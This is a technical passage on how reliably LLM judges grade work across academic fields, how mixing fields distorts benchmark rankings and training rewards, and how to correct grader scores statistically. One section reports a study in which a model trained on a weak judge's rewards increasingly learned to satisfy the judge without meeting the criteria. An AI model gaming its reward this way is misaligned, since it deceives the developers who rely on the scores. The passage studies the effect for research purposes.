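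An expert can test for this cause by changing content and style separately. For example, the expert could take a good legal answer and write one version that is still polished but cites the wrong provisions, and another that gets the law right but is clumsily written. If the criteria give style little weight, a grader that attends to substance should mark the first version down heavily and the second only slightly. A merely lenient grader may score both too high, but should still score the legally correct version much higher.

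### Vague or subjective criteria

Some criteria require more judgment than others. For example, "states the correct dose" is easier to apply consistently than "is well written". A grader may therefore look worse in a field simply because the field's experts chose less specific criteria.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the scoring criterion from other influences in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Three people and five LLM judges used three criteria to score the same 1,182 AI answers, written in eight Indian languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Task quality covered requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers classified the other two criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content), as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

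| Criterion | LLM judge with human | Human with human | Judge's share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

People also agreed less with each other on the subjective criteria, which would lower any judge's correlation with them. A standard correction takes this into account. If the raters' individual errors are independent, a judge's correlation with the view they share is roughly

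$$\frac{r_{\text{judge–human}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{human–human}}}}$$

The result is 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations. Human disagreement therefore explains only part of the drop.

In all three subject areas, the judges' agreement with people was 85–92% of the human level on task quality and 49–66% on the subjective criteria, so the criterion mattered much more than the subject. A benchmark that scores physics on numerical results and history on depth of argument could show a large gap in agreement between the fields even if its judge had equal knowledge of both.

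Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On linguistic acceptability, the average score of all five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the mean score of two human raters, while the third human rater's scores correlated with that mean at 0.43. The judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but their agreement was partly based on something other than what the people valued.

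This comparison has only one verifiable criterion, so it can't show that every specific criterion works better. Hallucination is also a questionable example of a subjective criterion, since whether an answer invents facts is often a factual question. The judges had to rely on general knowledge, so some of their errors on that criterion may come from missing knowledge.

Researchers can test whether a criterion is too vague by replacing it with specific requirements and having the same experts and judge score the same work again. ProfBench's chemistry tasks would suit this test, because more capable judges did no better on them. If the judge agrees more with the experts but the experts agree no more with each other, the judge was probably misreading the old criterion. If the experts also agree more with each other, the old wording was unclear to them too.

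### Unsettled standards

Detailed marking rules can still leave some cases undecided, and qualified people then mark the same work differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 answers on company and partnership law from 0 to 10. Each had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer.

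On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as the three most closely studied LLM judges did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for those judges.

The other three answers reached the right conclusion but didn't name the section of law that is decisive in the model answer. Under the marking rules, a right conclusion earns at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify how to mark an answer that omits the section. One examiner considered the omission fatal and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave marks from 6 to 8. These three answers lowered the examiners' alpha across all 15 answers to 0.36.

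None of the 26 LLM judges consistently took the strict examiner's view. Twenty-two gave the three answers an average score of at least 5, and three gave them an average between 4.5 and 5. The remaining judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, came closest to the strict examiner, giving two of the answers 1 or less but the third 5.5.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the judges' leniency. The three closely studied judges all identified the missing section in their comments on every disputed answer, so they detected the omission but treated it as less serious. Skill at the exam also made little difference. Eight of the models were also tested on the exam, and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but both were much closer to the lenient examiners when grading the disputed answers.

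Where a field's standards are unsettled, the same automated grader can look good or bad depending on which expert supplies the labels. Over all 15 answers, Claude 4.7 Opus's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of one of the more lenient examiners but 0.32 with those of the strict one. A law school that hired only the strict examiner might reject a grader that another examiner would have approved. If the school instead chose the grader that agreed best with the examiners' average, it would probably get one that followed the majority, and its marking would no longer reflect the minority view.

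The evidence comes from only three answers, all with the same omission, and one strict examiner. If few Thai examiners share that examiner's view, it is not surprising that few LLM judges do. The study is better evidence that a gap in the rules can divide experts than that LLM judges always miss minority views.

Researchers can test whether a field's standard is unsettled by having several experts mark the same work independently and checking, item by item, where they agree. If the grader's apparent errors occur mostly where the experts disagree, the standard is probably unsettled. If the experts agree on the items the grader appears to get wrong, another cause is more likely.

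### Standards that differ between fields

Experts in the same field may agree with each other but value different things from experts in other fields. The REF's guidance, for example, mentioned logistical difficulty only for the health and life sciences. A large international replication study might therefore score well in health but poorly in the humanities (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023, *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*).

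They examined 8,015 journal articles that co-authors at different universities had submitted to different REF panels. Two panels gave an article the same number of stars 58.9% of the time. Agreement was higher for articles with many submissions, so the researchers extrapolated the trend to articles submitted only once and estimated 53% agreement. For two assessments within one field, they estimated 70%. Two articles picked at random would have the same score 38.5% of the time.

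The difference between 53% and 70% is weak evidence. Many panels seem to have checked duplicate submissions against each other, which pushed agreement within panels to almost 99%. Thelwall and colleagues had to base their estimate of independent scoring on 44 archaeology articles, and they call their conclusions about agreement rates tenuous.

The evidence is stronger that some panels were stricter than others. The clinical medicine panel disagreed with another panel 1,522 times, and its score was 0.56 stars lower on average in those cases. The sport panel disagreed 255 times, and its score was 0.55 stars higher on average. Across all shared articles, including those where panels agreed, clinical medicine scored about 0.19 stars lower than other panels and sport about 0.27 stars higher. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of articles that panels share, since some fields may value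 collaboration with other disciplines more than others.

Differences in how strictly REF panels scored articles may partly explain why ChatGPT was lenient in some fields and harsh in others, but they can't be the whole explanation. A grader that applied one standard everywhere would look lenient compared with a strict panel and harsh compared with a generous one. ChatGPT was lenient in clinical medicine, physics and history, where the panels were comparatively strict, and harsh in sport and architecture, where they were comparatively generous. But it was also lenient in agriculture and allied health, even though those panels were among the more generous.

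Experts' standards may also include preferences that others would dispute. *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality* (2022) found that some panels gave lower scores to qualitative research, and raised the concern that these panels undervalued it. A grader that disagrees with experts on such work predicts their scores less reliably, but it isn't necessarily worse at assessing the quality of research.

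A grader may look more lenient in one field because that field's experts score more strictly. To test this, experts from both fields can score work that both are qualified to assess, such as medical statistics papers for clinicians and statisticians. If one group scores the same papers half a star lower, and the grader looks half a star more lenient in that group's field, the difference in strictness is enough to explain the gap. The grader should still rank work correctly within each field if the experts differ only in strictness, but its rankings may also be less accurate if the fields value different qualities.

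### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Errors concentrate on questions the judge can't answer | Supply a correct reference answer |
| Notation and units | Correct answers fail when written in an unusual form | Rewrite correct answers, and change one symbol in others |
| Surface quality taken for substance | Polished but wrong work scores high | Change content and style separately |
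| Vague or subjective criteria | Agreement varies by criterion in every field | Replace the criterion with specific requirements |
| Unsettled standards | Experts disagree on the same items as the grader | Compare experts' marks item by item |
| Different standards between fields | The grader looks lenient in one field and harsh in another | Have experts from both fields score the same work |

Several of these tests affect more than one cause of poor grading. A model answer supplies missing knowledge, but it can also clarify a vague criterion by showing the judge what the experts expect. In BFF-Bench, human references raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.46 to 0.59 even on questions it had answered correctly. In the Thai study, removing the model answer lowered agreement among the three closely studied judges from 0.77 to 0.47. Without it, the judges may have lacked legal knowledge, a common standard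 or both.

Making a criterion more specific has the same problem. Changing "calculates the acidity correctly" to "gives a pH of 9.05" makes the criterion clearer but also gives the judge the answer. A better comparison tests both the vague and the specific criterion with and without a reference. If the reference closes the gap whichever criterion the judge uses, missing knowledge is the more likely cause. If the specific criterion still helps when the judge already has the reference, the vague wording was probably part of the problem.

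In the Polish exam, GPT-4o may have given high marks because it paid attention to style, was generally lenient or failed to recognise invalid provisions. The published results give only one committee mark per criterion, so they don't show how much the examiners disagreed. The individual scores for the humanities articles in the REF have been lost, so it is impossible to check whether ChatGPT made its errors on articles that experts found hard to judge.

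None of these studies applied all six tests to the same work in several fields, so they can't show how much of a gap each cause explains. A team with a limited budget should start by comparing its experts' marks, because the other tests are hard to interpret until it knows how well the experts agree. Giving the grader a reference answer is a sensible next step for questions with definite answers, but changing content and style separately is usually more useful for essays and research papers.

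## How mixing fields distorts a result

A grader can rank two AI systems correctly in both physics and chemistry but still rank them incorrectly when the results are combined. Combining fields can also create the appearance of progress when no system has changed, or fill a shortlist with work from one field. These errors follow from simple arithmetic, regardless of why the grader is less reliable in one field than in another.

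### From the true pass rate to the reported one

Suppose an AI system answers a share $\theta$ of a field's questions correctly. The grader passes most of the correct answers, but also some wrong ones. If $s$ is its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity, it reports a pass rate of

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c)$$

The pass rate an automated judge reports includes both the correct answers it passes and the wrong answers it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.7). For a system that is right half the time, the reported pass rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. For one that is right 90% of the time, it is 81% + 3% = 84%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel when a system is right 75% of the time, so it overrates systems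 below that level and underrates those above it. Leniency in a field therefore depends on the quality of the work as well as on the grader.

The same formula can be rearranged as

$$p = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,\theta$$

The first part is the same for every system, so it drops out when two systems answer the same questions:

$$p_A - p_B = (s+c-1)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by $s+c-1$. This factor is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It is 0.6 for the judge in the example, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.

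Medical researchers see the same effect in studies that misclassify patients. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, explains that when errors are equally likely in both groups, they usually bias the measured difference between the groups towards zero. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* found this in two case studies, where misclassified responses made treatments look less effective than they were.

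Within one field, this shrinkage makes real differences between systems harder to detect but doesn't change their order. Averaging results from fields with different shrinkage factors can put the systems in the wrong order.

### How the wrong system comes out ahead

Suppose a benchmark gives physics and chemistry equal weight. In physics, the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. In chemistry, its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.6. System A is better at chemistry, and system B is better at physics.

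| | Physics: true | Physics: reported | Chemistry: true | Chemistry: reported | Average: true | Average: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 59% | 80% | 72% | 70% | 65.5% |
| System B | 75% | 72.5% | 60% | 64% | 67.5% | 68.25% |

System A's chemistry score, for example, is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.72. Grading errors multiply the gap between the two systems by 0.9 in physics and 0.4 in chemistry, so B's 15-point lead in physics shrinks to 13.5 points, while A's 20-point lead in chemistry shrinks to 8. The grader still identifies the better system in each field, but it gives B the higher average when A's should be higher.

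Unequal errors thus act as hidden weights. The fields were meant to count equally, but a true difference in physics now counts 2.25 times as much as the same difference in chemistry. Even when the measured order is correct, the measured margin can be close to zero. If A were right on 95% of the chemistry questions, its true overall lead would be 10 points, but its measured lead would be a quarter of a point.

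A similar reversal appears in real data from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. LLM judges then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows the results for one judge, Mistral Large. A positive gap means Gemma was ahead.

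| Subject | Factor for Gemma's answers | Factor for Qwen's answers | True gap (points) | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 |

In an equally weighted average, Gemma was truly ahead by 2.2 points, but the judge's verdicts put Qwen ahead by 1.4. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Qwen ahead by about 4.5 points.

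Shrinkage alone can't explain these results, because multiplying a difference by a positive factor never reverses the order of two systems within a single field. In biology, the judge's errors also depended on which model had written the answer. On the questions Fiedler used to measure those errors, the judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The formula for differences assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system, so it doesn't hold here.

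The accurate figure in law is no more reassuring, because the judge could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and overrated both models by nearly the same amount. Fiedler attributes the match to coincidence.

The scoring method may make the judges look worse than they were, because it counted an answer as correct if its letter matched the key, whereas the judges had to decide whether the reasoning supported the answer. A judge that rejected a lucky guess would have followed its instructions but been marked wrong.

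### A score that moves with the field mix

Suppose a third system is right on half the questions in both physics and chemistry. The grader from the worked example reports 50% in physics and 60% in chemistry. The system therefore scores 52% on a test that is 80% physics and 20% chemistry, and 58% on a test with those proportions reversed. A developer who switched from the first test to the second would see the score rise by six points even though the system had not changed.

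The same thing can happen when a grader scores two systems on different work. If one company's customers ask mostly about chemistry and another's mostly about physics, two equally good systems can score 58% and 52%. The grader's leniency no longer cancels out in the comparison, because the two systems have different shares of their answers in the field it grades leniently.

A perfect grader's pooled result also changes with the mix of fields, but that change reflects real differences between the systems. System A is better at chemistry, so it truly beats system B overall when chemistry makes up more than 43% of the questions. The imperfect grader puts A ahead only when chemistry exceeds 63%, so it ranks the wrong system first when the share is between 43% and 63%.

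Published benchmarks differ widely in their mix of subjects, even when they have similar purposes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a language model to sort benchmark questions by subject. Humanities and social science made up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, but more than half of those in MMLU, a general knowledge test. In a Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions were on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model's scores on the English and Korean tests could therefore differ because of the subjects as well as the language.

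The same study compared 15 open models by subject. Between science and the art and sports category, 29.5% of model pairs changed order. Among pairs whose overall scores were within five points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the typical gap within a subject category was 4.70 points. Models with nearly equal overall scores often had different strengths, so a hidden change in subject weights can decide which one scores higher.

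### One cut-off for several fields

Many decisions depend on whether a piece of work scores above a cutoff. For instance, a university might shortlist every article that a grader scores at 3.5 or higher. Suppose the true scores in each field follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cutoff is then one standard deviation above the mean, so 16% of the articles in each field should pass.

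If the grader is 0.3 points too lenient in one field, 34% of the articles in that field pass, because a true score of 3.2 is enough. If the pool had equal numbers of articles from this field and an accurately graded one, about two-thirds of the shortlist would come from the leniently graded field. In a field where the grader is 0.3 points too harsh, only 5% would pass. A small error in the average has such a large effect because many articles score close to the cutoff.

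Random errors can raise the pass rate too. If the grader has no leniency in a field but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 20% of the articles pass instead of 16%. More articles lie just below the passing line than just above it, so random errors move more articles above the line than below it.

AI developers apply such cut-offs at large scale when they choose web pages for training language models. *Organize the Web* (2025) examined quality filters, which score pages so that developers can keep the highest-scoring ones. A filter applied to the whole web keeps a larger share of some topics than of others, so it sets the mix of topics without anyone choosing it.

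To measure this effect, the researchers copied the mix of topics and page formats that a filter had produced, but picked pages at random within each group. For one filter, this alone reproduced 84% of its average benefit to the trained model. Most of that filter's value therefore came from the kinds of pages it favoured, not from finding better pages of the same kind. A preference between topics isn't always a fault, but developers should know they are applying one. For the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), developers instead sorted pages into 24 topics, used quality scores to select within each, and set the topics' shares separately.

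### Correlations over pooled fields

A grader that cannot rank work within any field can still correlate highly with the experts when the fields are pooled. Suppose two fields have equally many articles. The experts' scores average 3.4 in the first field and 2.6 in the second, and the grader's average 3.3 and 2.7. Within each field, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are uncorrelated. The pooled correlation is still about 0.74, because both the experts and the grader score the first field higher on average.

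The experts' field averages lie 0.4 from their overall mean, and the grader's lie 0.3 from its own. The correlation over all the articles is therefore

$$r = \frac{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0}{\sqrt{(0.4^2+0.2^2)(0.3^2+0.2^2)}} \approx 0.74$$

The zero in the numerator is the contribution from within the fields. This grader detects only which field the experts score more highly, so using it to choose between two chemistry articles would be no better than chance. Differences between fields may also account for some of ChatGPT's pooled correlation of 0.420 with REF scores.

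Pooling can also hide a grader's skill. In the earlier table of six invented essays, the grader ranks the essays perfectly within each field, but its pooled correlation with the experts is only 0.51.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports the first of these problems in real scores, though across individual questions rather than fields. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena users. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but among answers to the same question the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

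Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By the same arithmetic as in the two-field example, agreement about answers to the same question contributed about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which questions tended to get good answers. Landesberg notes that a pooled figure can still suit comparisons of models over many questions.

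*Ties Matter* (2023) describes how the annual competition in machine translation has used correlations within each source sentence in some years and pooled correlations in others. The choice can change which grader looks best. In English-to-Russian results reported by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), one version of the MetricX grader ranked first by the correlation within sentences and sixth by the pooled correlation.

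### Unequal graders as training rewards

In training, the grader's verdict becomes the model's reward. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that leniency has no effect under this method if it applies equally to all answers in a field. It raises the group's average as much as it raises each answer's reward.

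What remains is the grader's ability to tell right from wrong. The method usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, $\sigma$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a correct answer's adjusted reward then exceeds a wrong answer's by an average of

$$\frac{s+c-1}{\sigma}$$

If half the model's answers are correct, a perfect grader gives an advantage of 2.0. The grader from the worked example gives 1.8 in physics and 0.82 in chemistry. In mixed training, each chemistry question would therefore push the model towards correct answers less than half as strongly as each physics question.

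Rad and colleagues predict that a model learns more slowly as the factor falls, learns nothing at zero and gets worse below zero. They saw this pattern when they added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python programs. Their theory also predicts that a model that learns more slowly still reaches the same accuracy eventually. But developers stop training after a limited amount, and Gupta and Joshi report that random errors then lower final accuracy too.

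Simple checkers that compare answers with a key by fixed rules can be much more reliable in one field than in another. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, these checkers accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. A model trained on both subjects with these checkers would receive a much weaker signal in science.

Random errors may still do less damage than these figures suggest. In programming experiments from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score was 0.892 when the reward wrongly passed 5% of bad programs and failed 5% of good ones. When both error rates were 30% (a factor of 0.4), the best score was 0.869. These scores are the peaks of single training runs, so they don't show how much longer the model took to learn with more errors.

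Errors are more dangerous when a model can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used the same judges to provide rewards in medicine and science, with a separate training run for each judge in each field. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of three stronger LLMs. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science.

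Training made this false credit more common. Among criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Science had more false credit than medicine with either judge, although the panel members were themselves LLMs.

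Neither Rad and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model on several academic fields, so we can only infer from their results that a badly graded field will fall behind in mixed training. A field can also fall behind for other reasons. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models on equal proportions of programming, mathematics, number puzzles and financial questions. They measured the gradients, which determine how each task changes the model. Squared gradients were up to 15 times larger for programming than for mathematics, even though programming showed some of the smallest improvements.

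*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to tasks that lag behind, because strong gains on some tasks can hide a lack of progress on others. But it measures progress by the rewards, so if the grader is lenient in chemistry, chemistry will seem further ahead than it is and may get too little training. If the model has learned to exploit the chemistry grader, extra training in chemistry could make the exploitation worse.

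It may be better to fix the rewards first. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a paper on two models that handle images and text, describes a separate checker for each kind of task and recommends testing each checker on typical answers. It notes, for example, that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to copy text from an image.

### When mixing does no harm

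If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in every field, the pooled result behaves like a result from one field. The reported pass rate may still be wrong, but systems that answer the same questions keep their true order. Apart from sampling error, the order of two systems is also preserved if one leads in every field and the grader treats both alike. The grader may shrink the lead by a different factor in each field, but no lead reverses as long as every factor is positive.

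When each system leads in some fields, a simple check can show whether the pooled order is safe. The sum of the reported winner's leads, each multiplied by its field's weight, is divided by the sum of its deficits, weighted in the same way. If the result is larger than the ratio of the grader's highest factor to its lowest, the reported winner is truly ahead. In the worked example, system B leads by 13.5 points in physics and trails by 8 in chemistry, a ratio of about 1.7. This is below the factor ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so B's win is not safe. If B trailed by only 4 points in chemistry, the ratio would be about 3.4 and B would be truly ahead.

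This check requires at least rough estimates of the grader's errors in each field. Unequal errors act as hidden weights on the fields, so a user without those estimates can change the fields' weights and see whether the systems' ranking holds. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment banking tasks, similarly varied the weights of its grading criteria. Tripling the weight of one category at a time, or changing the scale of the weights, moved no system by more than one place.

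Other rankings change more easily. *BenchScope* (2026) applied random weights to the six parts of a large public ranking of language models. The leader changed in 12% of trials when the weights were nearly equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. When first place depends this heavily on the weights, unequal grading could easily determine it.

A large gap between results can remain even when the grader's error rates differ widely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a given catalogue. The judge was wrong on 2.3% of items for the film site MovieLens, 7.5% for the review site Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. But the study compared rates as far apart as 93.8% and 48.9%. Even if every error on two of the catalogues had widened the gap between their rates, the errors would explain less than 30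 of those 45 percentage points. Correcting for the errors did not change the order of the catalogues.

Automatic graders can rank systems correctly even when their scores for individual items are unreliable. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, while agreement on single items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

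## Correcting a grader's scores field by field

If experts have scored some of the work in every field, a user can correct the grader's results before combining them. This correction can undo the reversal between systems A and B in the physics and chemistry example. It works best where the grader is fairly accurate. Where the grader is inaccurate, the experts' scores alone may give a better estimate than the grader's corrected scores.

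### Correcting a pass rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same method works for a grader's pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by taking the equation for the reported pass rate $p$ and solving it for the true rate $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

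As before, $s$ is the grader's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. In chemistry these were 0.8 and 0.6, so system A's reported 72% becomes (0.72 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.4 = 80%, which is its true rate. System B's 64% becomes 60%. In physics, where both error rates were 5%, A's reported 59% becomes 60% and B's 72.5% becomes 75%. The averages are then 70% for A and 67.5% for B, so A is correctly ahead.

A single correction for both fields can't remove B's false lead. Suppose the user averages the grader's sensitivity and specificity over the two fields, getting 0.875 and 0.775, and uses them to correct the pooled scores of 65.5% and 68.25%. The corrected scores are 66.2% and 70.4%, so B's lead grows from 2.75 points to 4.2. Other shared rates would change the size of the lead but not its direction, because the formula always keeps the higher pooled score higher as long as the grader is better than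 chance. The user has to correct each field's scores before averaging them.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by $s+c-1$ enlarges random errors as well as real differences. It multiplies the sampling variance of the pass rate by $1/(s+c-1)^2$, which is about 1.2 in physics and 6.25 in chemistry. The margin of error therefore grows by about 10% in physics and becomes 2.5 times as large in chemistry.

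The sensitivity and specificity are also uncertain, because they come from a limited calibration sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that includes this:

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the grader has scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration sample. Suppose that in each field the grader scores 1,000 of system A's answers, and experts label another 200 chosen at random. The corrected pass rate then has a margin of error of about 5 points in physics and 16 in chemistry. In chemistry, averaging the 200 expert labels alone would give a margin of only 5.5 points.

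Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader is more precise than the same number of expert labels used alone. A grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even if it can grade an unlimited amount of work. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

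The correction can also produce impossible results when the calibration sample contains very little bad work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for the film catalogue from only three items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers are similar, replaces negative results with zero, but this does not make the estimates more precise.

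### Adding the experts' average difference

Prediction-powered inference uses the expert labels differently. It takes the grader's average score over all the work in a field and adds the average amount by which the experts' scores exceed the grader's on the calibration sample. In the chemistry example, the grader passes 72% of system A's answers, and the experts' pass rate on the calibration sample is 8 points higher than the grader's, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The method works equally well for scores on a scale.

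Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply this separately to each group of items and add up the results. With fields as the groups, and $w_k$ as the weight of field $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_k w_k\left[\bar g_k + \overline{(e-g)}_k\right]$$

and its variance is

$$\sum_k w_k^2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{g,k}}{N_k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e-g,k}}{n_k}\right]$$

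In these formulas, $g$ is the grader's score, $e$ is the experts' score, $N_k$ is the number of items that only the grader has scored and $n_k$ is the size of the calibration sample. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the within-field variances of $g$ and of the gap between $e$ and $g$.

If the grader is poor, that gap can vary more than the experts' verdicts do, and using the grader makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the grader's scores by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the method above, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the expert labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74 in physics and 0.26 in chemistry. The table compares the margins of error for system A, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 expert labels in each field.

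| Method | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.8 points | ±16.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points | ±7.3 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.9 points | ±5.2 points |

In physics, adding the grader's scores to the expert labels makes the estimate much more precise. In chemistry the scores add almost nothing, and the main benefit of PPI++ is that it keeps them from making the estimate much worse.

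The Rogan–Gladen correction does have one advantage. A user can sometimes apply it to a new system without new expert labels, which isn't safe with prediction-powered inference. For example, adding the 8-point difference measured on system A's chemistry answers to system B's reported 64% would give 72%, when B's true rate is 60%. The difference depends on the share of good answers, as Lee and colleagues show, but sensitivity and specificity don't have to.

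But the grader's error rates may still differ from one system to another, as they did in Fiedler's comparison of two small language models, Gemma and Qwen. The next table gives several estimates of Gemma's lead in points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Shared" means that one set of error rates was used for both models, and "separate" means that each model had its own calibration sample.

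| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

With shared error rates, the correction made the judge's mistake worse in both subjects. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but in biology the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead in biology, and it overstated the lead by ten points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between systems. A benchmark with ten fields and two systems would therefore need 20 calibration samples, one for each system in each field.

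### Dividing the experts' time between fields

Expert labels help most in fields that have a large weight in the result and where the gap between expert and grader scores varies most. Fisch and colleagues show that the best number of labels for a field is proportional to $w_k\,\sigma_{e-g,k}$, the field's weight times the standard deviation of that gap. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.22 in physics and 0.48 in chemistry, so with equal weights, about 270 of 400 labels should go to chemistry. Compared with an equal split, this reduces the part of the variance that comes from expert labels by about 12%.

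This rule minimises the error in the combined result. A user who also needs a reliable figure for physics alone has to set a minimum number of physics labels.

In simulations with two groups of items, Fisch and colleagues found that treating the groups separately helped a great deal when the grader's bias or noise differed between them, and made no difference when the groups were alike. On real summaries, 300 human ratings with their method were about as informative as 600 without it. But they formed the groups in the real data using the grader's own scores, not subject areas, so the reduction in human ratings needed may differ for academic fields.

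The best split also depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before the experts start work. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026; a different team from InsightPro's) tested several ways to allocate a limited number of human labels. They started with a simple method, in which they sorted the items in each group into ten bins by automatic score, had people label the same share of every bin, and averaged the human labels with each bin weighted by its size. They used the automatic scores to choose which items people labelled, but did not include them in the average.

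Further correction with the grader's scores improved only slightly on this simple method, reducing the mean squared error by 1% to 5%. Giving some bins more labels than others sometimes reduced the error more, but increased it when the grader was confident about items on which human verdicts varied. Using a first batch of labels to plan the rest reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data.

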